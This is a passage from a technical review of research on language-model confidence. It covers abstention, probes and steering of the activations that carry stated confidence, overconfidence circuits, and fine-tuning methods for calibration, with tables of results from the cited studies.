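| GPT-4o | 0.587 | 0.707 | 0.742 | 0.845 |
| Qwen 3 235B | 0.557 | 0.653 | 0.734 | 0.673 |

The average for the answer probability is about zero, but the models differ. For Gemma 3 and GPT-4o, the answer probability also predicted abstention better than it predicted correctness, and for GPT-4o it predicted abstention better than the stated phrases did. The contrast between the two measures is clearest in Gemma 4.

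Four reasoning models gave a similar result for stated confidence, with a positive difference in 15 of 16 combinations and a median difference of 0.16. Their answer probabilities are a weaker comparison, because even when Kumaran measured them partway through or just after the reasoning, they were worse than stated confidence at identifying right answers in four of seven cases.

Part of the advantage for stated confidence may come from the prompts. The prompts for confidence and for the final decision both included the model's earlier answer for it to judge, while the answer probability came from a prompt without an earlier answer. Two judgments of the same answer should agree with each other more than either agrees with a measurement taken before the answer existed.

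### Noise or a separate signal?

A threshold can produce the same pattern even if stated confidence is only a noisy estimate of correctness. Suppose a model withholds every answer with a stated confidence below 60% and gives the rest. Stated confidence then predicts perfectly which answers the model withholds, with an AUROC of 1, even if it poorly predicts which answers are right.

To rule out this explanation, Kumaran used the answer probability as a stand-in for the model's evidence about correctness and subtracted the part of stated confidence that this probability predicted. For example, if answers with a probability of 0.8 usually have a stated confidence of 85%, an answer stated at 70% has a remainder of −15 points. Kumaran reasoned that if stated confidence were only a noisy estimate of correctness, the remainder would be noise and would predict neither correctness nor abstention.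 If stated confidence also reflected a separate readiness to commit, the remainder would predict abstention but not correctness.

For the stated phrases, the remainder predicted abstention with a median AUROC of 0.64 and correctness with a median of 0.49. That matches the second prediction, but the first prediction does not follow from the threshold explanation. For example, suppose two answers have the same evidence, worth a confidence of 70%, and noise adds 15 points to one and subtracts 15 from the other. The model states 85% and 55%, so with a threshold of 60% it keeps the first answer and withholds the second. The remainders predict both decisions perfectly, although they are pure noise. Noise that affects the decision and a separate readiness to commit produce the same statistical pattern, so this analysis can't distinguish between them.

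The analysis tests a different explanation, that stated confidence predicts abstention because it contains evidence about correctness that the answer probability misses. If so, the remainder should tend to predict correctness too. This test depends on how good a stand-in the answer probability is. For example, a familiar topic might raise both measures without making the answers more accurate. The calculation would then treat the two as related and subtract part of the answer probability from stated confidence, including the part that tracks correctness. This can push the remainder's AUROC for correctness below 0.5, as happened in several cases, and could hide real evidence in stated confidence.

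A regression that predicts correctness from all the measures together avoids this problem. In the models that did not reason, each stated measure typically added about 2% of the total explained variation beyond the others, so stated confidence seems to contain little extra evidence about correctness in these models. Its link to abstention after removing the part related to answer probability varies a great deal. When Kumaran removed that part on SimpleQA, GPT-4o's phrases kept only 17% of their power to predict abstention, while its numerical ratings kept 52%.

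### What the activations predict

Stronger evidence for a separate signal comes from activations recorded before the models were told they could withhold an answer. Kumaran trained linear probes on activations taken from Gemma 3 and Gemma 4 just after they answered.

| | Gemma 3 27B | Gemma 4 31B |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC for the later decision | 0.95 | 0.94 |
| AUROC for correctness | 0.64 | 0.66 |
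| AUROC for the decision from all confidence measures combined | 0.65 | about 0.82 |

The activations evidently contain much information about the decision that neither the answer probability nor stated confidence captures. Some of this information, though not most, was present before the answer. A probe on Gemma 4's activations at the end of the question, before the list of options, predicted the decision with an AUROC of 0.68.

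In Gemma 4, the activations also fell into two clusters along the probe's direction, and the smaller held 15.7% of the questions, close to the abstention rate of 15.3%. Kumaran concludes that the model's decision to answer or abstain was almost fixed before the choice was presented. The clusters are weaker evidence than the AUROC, which comes from questions held out from the probe's training. If Kumaran fitted the probe on the same 2,000 questions, some clustering would appear anyway, because activations have thousands of dimensions, enough for a probe to separate its own training examples into two groups.

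Gemma 4's decision to withhold an answer had little to do with whether the answer was right. It withheld 14.1% of its right answers and 16.9% of its wrong ones. A reliable internal signal for committing to an answer is therefore of limited use for withholding wrong answers.

Kumaran and colleagues found a related signal in Gemma 3's activations just before it answered. They first removed what both confidence measures could predict about abstention. They then also removed what could be predicted from the four answer probabilities, the gap between the top two, and how evenly the probability was spread. The activations still predicted abstention with an AUROC of 0.75. The evidence margin therefore leaves out a substantial part of what leads Gemma to abstain, and the researchers do not know what that part represents.

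The later study also improves on the earlier steering experiment. Kumaran built one direction from high and low stated confidence and another from high and low answer probability. Both came from activations in the phase with no option to abstain, so they could not simply represent abstaining. In Gemma 4, Kumaran removed the part the two directions shared from each, then used them to steer the later decision about whether to abstain. Pushing towards low stated confidence raised abstention, while pushing towards high confidence had a smaller effect, perhaps because abstention was already rare. The direction for answer probability also changed the decision, so each signal can influence abstention separately. Finding where in the network stated confidence forms requires other interventions.

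### Changing an answer after advice

A model can also act on its confidence by changing its answer. In their study of city latitudes, Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues gave a model advice after its first answer and varied whether it could still see that answer. Seeing the answer made the model more confident in it and less likely to change it. But the model gave too much weight to advice against the answer, compared with advice in its favour.

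In the commitment study, the models saw their own answer both when they stated their confidence and when they decided whether to keep it. If seeing the answer makes a model favour it more on some questions than on others, stated confidence and the decision will be correlated for reasons unrelated to correctness. Removing the information about who gave the answer from one of the two prompts would help to test this.

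### Cautious prompts and the criterion

In signal detection theory, a cautious instruction should shift the criterion without changing sensitivity. Cacioli found that cautious prompts did not cleanly shift the criterion. Kumaran's data allow a more direct test, because only the instruction for the final decision changed while the answers stayed the same. One version of the instruction warned that some questions had no correct answer and advised the model to be safe, and the other omitted this.

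If withholding a wrong answer counts as a hit and withholding a right answer counts as a false alarm, the published rates for SimpleQA give the following values. A lower criterion means the model withholds answers more readily.

| Model | Withheld, cautious | Withheld, neutral | d', cautious | d', neutral | Criterion, cautious | Criterion, neutral |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 72.2% | 34.6% | 0.63 | 0.46 | −0.70 | 0.34 |
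| Gemma 3 27B | 68.1% | 46.4% | 0.37 | 0.36 | −0.49 | 0.08 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 15.3% | 3.3% | 0.12 | 0.39 | 1.02 | 1.84 |
| Qwen 3 235B | 9.0% | 10.4% | 0.37 | 0.40 | 1.31 | 1.22 |

Gemma 3 behaved almost exactly as the theory predicts, with a large change in criterion and almost none in sensitivity. GPT-4o's criterion moved even further, though its sensitivity may have changed as well. Qwen's results hardly changed. Gemma 4 withheld more answers under the cautious prompt but seems to have been worse at choosing which ones to withhold.

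Prompts can therefore shift the criterion in some models. The difference from Cacioli's result may be due to the fixed answers and the explicit choice to answer or abstain, which Cacioli's temperature experiments lacked. The low values of d' matter more in practice, because a cautious prompt made GPT-4o withhold 65% of its right answers along with 85% of its wrong ones.

### Changing the cost of an error

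Servajean and Servajean tested the criterion without an option to abstain. They used the same three two-choice tasks as in their confidence experiments.

In those earlier experiments, each model judged 20,000 sentences as positive or negative and 10,000 in each of the other tasks. The models differed more in how much evidence they had than in how well they used it. GPT-5's d' for detecting a deleted "the" was more than twice that of DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp or Mistral-Medium-2508. Its ratio of meta-d' to d' on that task was also higher, but the difference was too small for the researchers to call it practically important. In judging sentences as positive or negative, GPT-5 and Mistral had clearly higher ratios than DeepSeek, by 0.16 and 0.20.

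On those sentences, DeepSeek and Mistral were right less than half the time when they gave their lowest confidence rating, although they gave that rating on under 2% of trials. A misplaced criterion is enough to push accuracy below half. Suppose d' is 1.5 and a model labels a sentence positive only when the evidence is above 0.5. When the evidence is 0.3, the sentence has a 61% chance of being positive, but the model labels it negative and is right only 39% of the time.

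The researchers then warned the models in the prompt that one of the two answers carried a high risk, and compared the results with those from a prompt that mentioned no risk. All three models moved their criterion in the appropriate direction without being told to.

The theory also gives the best size for such a shift when we know how bad each error is relative to the other. If wrongly answering "positive" is five times as bad as wrongly answering "negative", and both kinds of sentence are equally common, a model should answer "positive" only when the odds are better than 5 to 1. With a d' of 1.5, this means moving the criterion from 0 to ln(5)/1.5, or 1.07. False alarms fall from 23% to 3%, and hits from 77% to 37%. If a prompt describes a risk only as high, we can't calculate the best shift, so we can test whether the model shifts in the right direction but not whether it shifts far enough.

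The direction of the change alone also doesn't show that a model takes its uncertainty into account. The model might give up "positive" answers at random whenever the prompt labels them as risky. In the same example, giving up half of them at random would lower hits to 39% and false alarms to 11%, and d' would fall from 1.5 to 0.92. If the model instead gave up the answers with the weakest evidence, d' would stay at 1.5. Comparing d' with and without the warning therefore separates a change of standard from random avoidance of the risky answer.

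## Interventions on the activations that carry confidence

Activations that correlate with a model's stated confidence may or may not cause it. To find out, researchers change the activations and check whether the stated confidence changes too.

### Four ways to intervene

Each layer of a language model computes activations for every token. A step called attention carries information only from earlier tokens to later ones. A researcher can therefore intervene on the activations at a particular token and layer.

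Activation steering works as in the abstention experiments, usually with a direction built from answers with high and low stated confidence. If adding the direction raises stated confidence and subtracting it lowers stated confidence, activations at that point can influence the confidence the model states. However, the direction may also include other differences between the two groups of answers.

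In patching, the researcher first damages the run, for example by replacing the answer's activations with averages so that they no longer identify the answer. The researcher then restores the original activations at one token and layer. If confidence recovers, those activations carry enough information to at least partly determine it. The reverse test replaces the activations at one token and layer with averages and leaves the rest of the run intact. If confidence changes, the model needed those activations, but if it doesn't, the same information may have been available elsewhere.

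Swapping inserts activations from one question into the model's run on another. Any swap may disrupt the model, so researchers compare activations from questions it answered with low confidence and with high confidence. If only the low-confidence activations lower the model's stated confidence, disruption can't be the whole explanation.

Attention blocking stops one token from taking in information from another. If this changes the output, the blocked route carried something relevant, but an unchanged output doesn't rule that out because the information may also have taken another route.

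### A confidence state just after the answer

*How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* used all of these methods on Gemma 3 27B, which has 62 layers. The prompt showed the model a trivia question and its earlier answer, followed by a newline, instructions for choosing one of ten confidence phrases, and "Confidence:". The model might work out its confidence at that final colon, or it might do so earlier and retrieve the result there. Activations at the newline can distinguish these possibilities, because the instructions come later and so can't affect them.

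| Intervention | Newline after the answer | Next token | Final colon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steering | Moves confidence, most at layers 21–25 | No effect | Moves confidence, most at layers 30–35 |
| Patching | Restores 24% of lost confidence at layer 25 | No recovery | Restores nearly all of it in late layers |
| Replacing with averages | Partial disruption, peaking at layer 25 | No effect | Partial disruption after layer 30 |
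| Swapping | Moves confidence towards the donor's, most at layer 26 | No effect | Same, in later layers |

The recovery at the final colon is unsurprising, since that token's activations lead directly to the output. The effects at the newline, which come from earlier layers, are more informative because they suggest that the model forms a confidence state just after the answer and retrieves it when it has to give a number or phrase.

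Attention blocking traced the route of the confidence information in a shorter prompt that asked for a digit from 0 to 9. Blocking the newline's attention to the answer changed about 20% of the digits, with the largest effect at layers 22 to 28. Blocking the final colon's attention to the newline changed about 21%, at layers 30 to 36. Blocking the final colon's attention to the question and answer changed only about 10%, no more than blocking its attention to the token after the newline.

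The results were less clear with the longer prompt. Cutting the final colon off from the newline had no effect, but cutting every later token off from the newline changed 20% of the replies, so the information probably passes through the hundred or more tokens of instructions in between. When the researchers cut all later tokens off from the answer, 70% of the replies changed. Restoring only the newline's access to the answer reduced this to 40%, so the newline carries much of the information but not all of it. The experiments are strong evidence against a fresh calculation at the final colon, but some of the calculation could still take place across the instructions.

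The swaps don't rule out that a donor's activations might contain something associated with low confidence, such as an obscure topic, and that later layers work out the number from that. The stronger steering also pushed activations slightly outside their usual range. Their cosine similarity to the originals was about 0.993, while 95% of natural pairs were at 0.998 or above. But changes of about the same size at the next token had no effect, so general disruption is an unlikely explanation.

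The paper concludes that the state forms automatically as the model generates its answer. In the experiments, though, the model was rereading an earlier answer in a new prompt. Its activations would match those of the original run only if all the preceding text were the same, and the original prompt, unlike the new one, began with the confidence instructions. The evidence therefore shows that the state forms when the model processes a finished answer, before any request for confidence in the new prompt.

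The main results also held for Qwen 2.5 7B and, in Gemma, for mathematics problems. In Magistral Small, a reasoning model, patching and swapping activations at the newline worked, but replacing them with averages had no effect. Probes found similar information at the end of the reasoning trace, which the model could have used as a backup.

### What the state contains

Stated confidence appears to reflect more than the answer's token log-probabilities. Six summaries of those log-probabilities (the mean, minimum, maximum and variance, and the values for the first and last tokens) together explained 10% of the variance in stated confidence. Adding the newline's activations at layer 40 explained a further 38%.

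The size of that difference depends on the analysis. With a differently tuned regression, the newline's activations alone explained about 75%. The comparison also favours the activations because they consist of thousands of numbers, while there are only six summaries. The summaries describe only the tokens the model wrote, so they leave out the evidence margin over rival answers.

Activations that explain more of the variation in stated confidence do not necessarily contain more information about correctness. On these questions, the mean log-probability predicted correctness better (AUROC 0.75) than stated confidence did (0.71). The activations may therefore predict stated confidence well partly because they capture its errors.

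### Before or after the answer

The researchers also intervened at the colon just before the answer, where the model computes the probabilities of the first answer token. Steering, patching and averaging there had no effect on stated confidence, and probes there explained only about 20% of its variance.

Kumaran and colleagues found more information at the corresponding position in their abstention study. Probes at that position explained 39% of the variance in Gemma's stated confidence and 58% of the variance in its calibrated answer probability. Steering there also changed how often the model abstained.

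The tasks explain part of the difference. In the abstention study, the prompt listed four options, so the model had already processed the possible answers and could compare them, whereas in the trivia study it had no answer to assess yet. The abstention data support this, because probes at the end of the question, before the options, explained almost none of the variance in either measure.

The methods also differ, because the 39% figure comes from probing, and nobody steered that position and then measured stated confidence. The model stated its confidence in a separate prompt, so the activations in the first prompt could have affected that confidence only through the answer the model chose. The effect of steering on abstention doesn't conflict with the trivia result either, because the model chooses between answering and abstaining at the position that was steered.

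Both results can be true. With listed options, information about confidence exists before the answer, but the number the model states later may still depend on a state that forms after the answer. A direct test would list the options, keep the answer fixed, and intervene before and after it in the same prompt. The trivia researchers ran part of this test on MMLU's multiple-choice questions. Patching the newline restored some confidence, though swaps worked mainly in one direction.

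### Detecting errors

A state that forms after the answer could also help a model notice mistakes. In *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors*, Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026) had Gemma 3 27B answer 7,227 trivia questions and report its confidence. They then showed it each answer, asked whether the answer was correct, and let it answer again. The model always chose the most probable token, so the second answer could not be better through sampling luck.

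Gemma accepted 98% of its right answers and 68% of its wrong ones. In signal detection terms, its sensitivity was 1.67, but its criterion of −1.34 shows a strong bias toward saying "correct". Accuracy rose from 75.5% to 79.2% on the second attempt.

The next table covers only the wrong answers. It shows how well each measure predicted which errors Gemma would flag and which it would correct when it changed its answer.

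| Measure | AUROC for flagging the error | AUROC for correcting it |
|---|---|---|
| Token log-probability | 0.481 | not given |
| Stated confidence | 0.737 | not given |
| Best combination of behavioural measures | 0.715 | 0.475 |
| Activations at the newline | 0.958 | 0.614 |

Token log-probability did not predict which errors the model would flag. Stated confidence did, but this may be partly because the model judges the same finished answer when it states its confidence and when it flags errors. The activations predicted flagged errors much better than stated confidence did, although their AUROC was 0.892 in another analysis in the paper. When the researchers damaged the answer's activations, patching the activations at the newline restored some of the model's ability to detect errors, so the information at the newline can affect the model's verdict.

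The result for corrections is more interesting because it concerns whether the model can find the right answer. But the AUROC of 0.614 is low and applies only to errors where the model changed its answer, so it is modest evidence that the activations contain knowledge the model didn't use in its first answer.

### Circuits that inflate confidence

A circuit is a set of connected model components that together produce some behaviour. In *Wired for Overconfidence*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) searched for the circuits that produce high stated confidence in wrong answers. They used two 3-billion-parameter models, from the Qwen and Llama families. Each model answered a question and then rated its confidence in the answer from 0 to 99.

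The search needed a quantity that varies smoothly, so they used the average logit of six high ratings minus that of six low ones. They then replaced the model's wrong answer with the right one and kept the cases in which this score fell sharply, meaning that the model was more confident in the wrong answer. Finally, they estimated how much each connection contributed to the difference.

Cutting the 3,000 most important connections, under 0.6% of the total, removed 74% to 79% of the score on two datasets. The most important components were mainly in the middle and late layers. In Qwen, eight of the top ten were the same on all three datasets.

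A further test replaced the wrong answer with other text. In one case, Qwen had said that Henry Feilden was an architect, when the right answer was "politician".

| Replacement | Example | Average change in score |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer | politician | −8.50 |
| Another name for the right answer | political leader | −8.24 |
| Plausible wrong answer | priest | −7.71 |
| Unrelated phrase | board game | −8.68 |

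All four replacements lowered confidence by about the same amount. Zhao and colleagues conclude that the circuit responds to which answer the model has committed to and is largely insensitive to whether that answer is right. That conclusion applies to cases chosen because the right answer lowered confidence. In cases where the right answer raised confidence, they found a circuit with none of the same top ten components. Stated confidence as a whole may therefore respond to correctness even if this circuit doesn't.

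Steering the top ten components away from high confidence reduced overconfidence considerably. For Llama on PopQA, a set of factual questions, expected calibration error (ECE) fell from 0.570 to 0.020. But Platt scaling, a standard correction that fits a curve from stated confidence to accuracy, had a lower ECE in all four comparisons. Zhao and colleagues present their method as evidence about the circuit and don't claim it is the best way to calibrate a model.

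Increasing the steering strength from 0.5 to 0.6 cut Llama's ECE from 0.063 to 0.020 but raised its Brier score from 0.146 to 0.161. The answers were the same at both settings, so the stronger steering probably made its confidence worse at separating right answers from wrong ones.

### First-order or second-order?

These experiments are evidence against the simplest first-order account, in which stated confidence is a readout of the answer's token log-probabilities. The log-probabilities explain little of the variation in stated confidence and don't predict which errors Gemma flags. Intervening just before the answer had no effect, and neither did steering the first answer token, whose activations produce the probabilities for the second.

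A broader first-order account is harder to rule out. A model might base its confidence on the total probability of every way of wording an answer. None of these studies measured that total, and the log-probability of one wording is a poor measure of it.

Kumaran and colleagues also argue that a first-order system can't detect its own errors, because it always assigns the most confidence to the answer it chose. This doesn't follow for open questions, where even the leading answer can have a probability well below 0.5. Error detection alone is therefore weak evidence for a second-order account. The better evidence is that log-probabilities failed to predict which errors the model detected.

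The circuit experiment doesn't clearly favour either account. A first-order signal should fall when a different answer replaces the model's own, and should fall further for "board game" than for "priest". An assessment of how well the answer fits the question should also separate these two answers. The circuit barely distinguished them, so it may add confidence to whatever the model has said.

Overall, the findings favour a second-order account, at least for Gemma on short factual questions. However, a second-order signal is not necessarily more accurate than the evidence behind the answer. In the error-detection study, stated confidence predicted correctness with an AUROC of 0.74, slightly below the 0.76 for log-probability.

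### Directions for accuracy and stated confidence

A model's stated confidence could be poor even if its activations contain information about whether its answer will be right, because the model may not use that information when it gives a number. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (Miao and Ungar, 2026) tested this idea on three open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters.

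One probe predicted how often the model would solve each problem in 50 attempts, using activations from a prompt that asked only for a solution. A second probe used activations from a prompt that asked the model to rate its chance of solving the problem without solving it, and predicted the chance the model stated. In Qwen2.5-7B, the first probe explained up to 55% of the variance on new problems and the second up to 85%. The two probes' directions were nearly at right angles, with a cosine below 0.04 at every layer.

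A right angle between two directions doesn't make their readings unrelated. If the probes have weights w₁ and w₂, and Σ is the covariance matrix of the activations, the correlation between their readings is

correlation = w₁ᵀΣw₂ / √(w₁ᵀΣw₁ × w₂ᵀΣw₂)

Suppose there are only two activations, each with a variance of 1, and their covariance is 0.8. If each probe reads one activation, the probes' directions are at right angles, but their readings have a correlation of 0.8.

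Miao and Ungar therefore also tested sets of directions. The strongest correlation they found between combinations of the two kinds of reading was 0.40, and at most layers the strongest was between 0.23 and 0.36. When they removed ten accuracy directions from the activations, the second probe kept 96% to 99% of its explained variance. The two signals thus seem weakly related, which is a stronger finding than the right angle alone.

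They also report that reasoning through a problem interferes with confidence. When one prompt asked for both a rating and a solution, the directions for high confidence and high accuracy were partly opposed, with a cosine as low as −0.63. But that prompt asked for the rating first, and the activations came from the end of the prompt, before the model had started on a solution, so the reasoning itself can't have caused the change, though the request to solve the problem might have.

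The steering direction came from asking each question with 11 different instructions, most of them urging more or less caution, and comparing the activations behind high and low confidence ratings. Steering Llama on mathematics problems moved its average stated confidence from 45% to as low as 18% or as high as 86%. Question difficulty can't explain the direction because the comparisons were between responses to the same question, but the direction may partly represent the cautious or confident tone of the instructions.

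They then combined the probe with steering. For each question, they used the first probe to estimate the model's accuracy, then chose the steering strength that should make the model state that estimate as its confidence. They averaged the stated confidence over 50 steered replies to get the final value.

| Model | ECE without steering | ECE with steering | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.149 | 0.037 | 4.0 times |
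| Mistral-7B | 0.351 | 0.033 | 10.6 times |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.360 | 0.107 | 3.4 times |

Miao and Ungar steer the model to state a probe's estimate of its accuracy, which considerably narrows the gap between stated confidence and accuracy. Most of the improvement comes from the probe, which was trained on records of which problems the model had solved. Reporting the probe's estimate directly would be simpler and might be as well calibrated, but Miao and Ungar don't include this comparison. Their result shows that information about accuracy is available and that stated confidence can be controlled, but not that the model uses this information when it states its confidence without steering.

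### What probes leave open

Information that a probe can read may have no influence on the output. In the trivia study, probes could read stated confidence from the token after the newline, but steering and patching there had no effect. Later layers may never use that copy of the information, or they may use a different copy.

The same limit applies to the probes that Sarfati and colleagues trained to predict whether a forecast by EF-8B would be right. On held-out questions, the best-calibrated probe ranked forecasts about as well as stated confidence did (AUROC 0.756 against 0.758) but had a lower calibration error (ECE 0.044 against 0.093). The probe was trained on outcomes, while the stated confidence had not been recalibrated. Because the two ranked forecasts about equally well, recalibrating stated confidence on the same outcomes might have removed much of the difference in ECE.

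Probes on other models did better. For GLM-4.5-Air, the probe had a higher AUROC than stated confidence (0.783 against 0.691), and the advantage remained after the researchers excluded attempts whose reasoning already mentioned a probability. For the smaller GLM-4.7-Flash, the difference after a similar control could be due to chance. On competition mathematics, a probe on a Qwen3-8B model trained for calibration ranked answers better than token log-probabilities did (0.929 against 0.865), but the probe's ECE was slightly worse than that of recalibrated stated confidence (0.143 against 0.125).

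Sarfati and colleagues also removed news articles from EF-8B's prompts or added misleading ones. Across 1,792 cases, the probe's estimate moved in the same direction as the stated forecast 84% of the time. In 107 cases, removing an article changed the forecast by more than five percentage points while the written reasoning showed no change beyond normal variation. The probe's estimate moved in the same direction as the forecast in 79% of these. The researchers call this a lie detector, and it could help an auditor find influences that the reasoning leaves out. But the edited prompt can change the activations and the forecast separately. To show that the forecast depends on what the probe reads, a researcher would have to move the activations along the probe's direction while keeping the prompt the same.

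*Improving Confidence Estimation in Language Models with Linear Representations of Ambiguity* tests how steering activations affects a model's judgements of ambiguity. The researchers paired ambiguous sentences with rewrites that had a single meaning, and used the average difference in activations as the steering direction. They then asked models whether a sentence was ambiguous and measured the log-probability of "Yes" minus that of "No". A direction that only made "Yes" more likely would shift this margin equally for both sentences, so they looked for a larger shift on the ambiguous one. Selectivity is the difference between the two shifts. For example, if steering moved the margin by 1.5 on ambiguous sentences and 1.0 on clear ones, the selectivity would be 0.5.

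The directions were only weakly selective and worked best in the lower-middle layers. Steering with them improved the calibration of answer probabilities on multiple-choice questions only sporadically. *Improving Confidence Estimation in Language Models with Linear Representations of Ambiguity* thus gives causal evidence that these directions affect judgments of ambiguity, but little evidence that models normally use them to set their confidence.

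## Training studies that try to make stated confidence match internal evidence

Training changes a model's weights, so its effects last, whereas steering changes the model's stated confidence only while someone intervenes on its activations. Most training has other aims but still changes confidence.

### What ordinary training does to confidence

Developers turn a base model into an instruct model by training it on example answers and human ratings. OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4 is the best-known account of a model losing calibration during this training. A single temperature adjustment largely corrected this loss in Kadavath and colleagues' model, which suggests that the training had preserved the ranking of the model's answers.

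Cacioli compared the base and instruct versions of Llama-3-8B on TriviaQA. Their sensitivity (d_a) was almost the same (1.45 for base, 1.39 for instruct), but their criteria differed (−1.92 and −2.40). Cacioli concludes that instruction tuning mainly changed how readily the model responds. But the criterion comes from log-probabilities, so the result shows only that the instruct model gave its answers higher probabilities. The two models' AUROCs differed more in that study but were close in Cacioli's corrected analysis of the same answers, which supports the finding of similar sensitivity. The comparison was exploratory and covered one pair of models.

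Many newer models also go through reinforcement learning, in which they attempt problems and training strengthens whatever earned a reward, usually one point for a right answer and none for a wrong one. Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B this way in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*. Its average confidence on competition mathematics rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98, and the variance fell from 0.006 to about 0.001. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) found that such training raised the average probability of both right and wrong responses from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, though right ones remained more probable.

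Training with a correctness reward can leave a model's stated confidence useless for telling its right answers from its wrong ones. In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B this way on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from several paragraphs. Afterwards its accuracy was 63%, and its stated confidence had an ECE of 0.37 and an AUROC of 0.50, exactly the values it would get by stating 100% every time. The answer probability had almost the same ECE (0.36) but an AUROC of 0.72, so it still carried information about the model's errors that the stated confidence lacked.

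### Three targets that can disagree

Training a model to state better confidence levels requires a target for each answer. Researchers have used the probability the model assigns to the answer, the agreement among its sampled answers, and whether the answer is correct.

Suppose a model reasons about the capital of Australia, then answers "Sydney" with probability 0.99. In ten attempts, it says Sydney seven times and Canberra three times. Across all questions where it behaves like this, its most common answer is right 40% of the time.

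| Target | Confidence to state | What the researcher needs |
|---|---|---|
| Answer probability | 99% | Token probabilities |
| Sample agreement | 70% | Repeated samples |
| Correctness | 40% | An answer key |

The capital is Canberra, so this answer's label is "wrong". The model could learn to state 0% here only if it could distinguish this question from similar ones it gets right. If it can't, 40% is the best number to state under a suitable scoring rule.

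### Why the Brier score rewards honest probabilities

Let p be the true chance that an answer is right and q the stated confidence. The Brier penalty is (1 − q)² if the answer is right and q² if it is wrong, so the expected penalty is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p)

The last term doesn't depend on q, and the first is zero only when q = p. If p is 0.7, stating 70% gives an expected penalty of 0.21, compared with 0.25 for stating 50% and 0.30 for stating 100%. A rule with this property is called a proper scoring rule.

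Similar-looking penalties do not always favour honest confidence. *Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning* (2026) suggests penalising the absolute difference between confidence and outcome. If an answer has probability p of being correct and the model states confidence q, the expected penalty is p(1 − q) + (1 − p)q. This is a straight line in q, so the model can always minimise it by stating either 0% or 100%. When p is 0.7, the expected penalty is 0.30 for stating 100% and 0.42 for stating the honest 70%.

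*ConfTuner* applies the Brier penalty to every number the model might state, weighted by the probability the model gives that number. The penalty is lowest when the model puts all its probability on the number closest to p.

### Training towards the answer probability

In *Direct Confidence Alignment*, Zhang, Mayowa and colleagues (2025) copied each model's responses to multiple-choice questions and replaced the stated confidence in each copy with the answer probability. They then used Direct Preference Optimization, which trains a model on pairs of responses, to make each edited copy more likely relative to the original. The table averages results over four question sets. The gap is the average distance between stated confidence and answer probability, in percentage points.

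| Model | Rank correlation before | Rank correlation after | Gap before | Gap after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.34 | 0.42 | 9.9 | 5.0 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.28 | 0.23 | 38.7 | 44.0 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.19 | 0.13 | 23.0 | 48.9 |

Only Gemma improved on both measures. Its stated confidence and answer probabilities were mostly above 90% before training, and Zhang and colleagues suspect that training partly reinforced this pattern. Stating high numbers more uniformly would narrow the gap between the two, but it shouldn't raise the rank correlation, which rose on all four sets, so Gemma probably also learned something about individual questions.

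Mistral's larger gap was mostly a constant offset. On one set, the gap averaged 52 points but the signed difference had a standard deviation of only 23, so stated confidence must have been off in one direction by at least 47 points on average. The training method may be responsible, since it rewards a difference between two responses and can move a model away from its old numbers without getting it to produce the new ones. Accuracy also changed, even though both versions of each response gave the same answer. Mistral's fell from 33% to 21% on TruthfulQA, while Llama's rose from 47% to 64% on a science test.

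### Teaching Gemma 3 4B from repeated samples

In *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence*, Cacioli preregistered an attempt to teach Gemma 3 4B to state a confidence based on ten of its own samples. The target ranged from 5% when no sample was correct to 95% when all ten were. It therefore required an answer key and reflected how often the model was right rather than how often its samples agreed. In the Sydney example, agreement is 70% but the success rate is 30%.

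The plan kept only questions whose most common answer was right, to avoid training the model on wrong answers. This left 1,107 of 2,000 trivia questions, nearly all with a target confidence of 95%. The trained model learned to state high confidence regardless of the question. Its AUROC fell from 0.554 to 0.509, and its accuracy fell from 57.2% to 49.6%. Under the preregistered rules, the study should have stopped at that point.

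Cacioli then ran an unplanned version with all 2,000 questions. AUROC rose to 0.774, compared with 0.501 for a control model trained on the same targets in shuffled order. The trained model almost always stated a confidence of either 5% or 95%. It was right on 22% of the answers it gave 5% confidence and 77% of those it gave 95%, so its ECE was about 0.18. Accuracy still fell to 49.7%.

Cacioli compares the 0.774 with an AUROC of 0.999 for the ten samples. But the 0.999 comes from counting correct samples, which requires the answer key. A fairer comparison is with linear probes on the original model's activations, which reached 0.805 in the last layer and 0.837 in a middle one. The training let the model express part of this information in words.

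### When the target is itself wrong

If a model's answer probabilities are overconfident, as Mariya found on medical questions, training the model to state them will make its stated confidence overconfident too. Users would also lose the warning they get when stated confidence and answer probability disagree. Zhang and colleagues respond that they aim for transparency rather than accuracy, and accept that their method is most useful when the internal probability is better calibrated than the stated confidence.

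A stronger approach is to correct the target before or after training on it. In *Generalization of Fine-Tuned Uncertainty Communication and Metacognition in Large Language Models*, Steyvers, Belem and Smyth (2025) measured how often answers at each level of agreement were right and used that accuracy as the target. If answers with full agreement are right 70% of the time, the model learns to state 70% confidence in them. On new questions from the three training domains, GPT-4.1-mini's ECE fell by 0.57 on average and its AUROC rose by 0.17, with no clear change in accuracy.

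In *Annotation-Efficient Universal Honesty Alignment*, Ni, Bi and colleagues (2025) first trained models to predict how much their own sampled answers agree, using a large set of questions that needed no answer key. They then corrected those predictions by training on 1,000 questions with known answers. This achieved about 98% of the performance of training on more than 560,000 labelled questions. An extra output layer computes the confidence from the model's activations before the model answers, so the method is closer to a probe than to stated confidence.

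Converting agreement to accuracy corrects the confidence values but cannot separate answers that have the same agreement. An answer that the model repeats in every sample would get 70% confidence whether it is right or wrong. Training on correctness labels can separate right answers from wrong ones with the same agreement, if the activations contain information about correctness that agreement does not capture.

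### ESMA and the yes-or-no question

Park, Meyerson and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know*, trained models to predict whether they could answer a trivia question. Each model answered the question in one prompt and made the prediction in another, and the reward depended on both replies.

| | Says "yes" | Says "no" |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer | 2 | 1 |
| Wrong answer | 0 | 1 |

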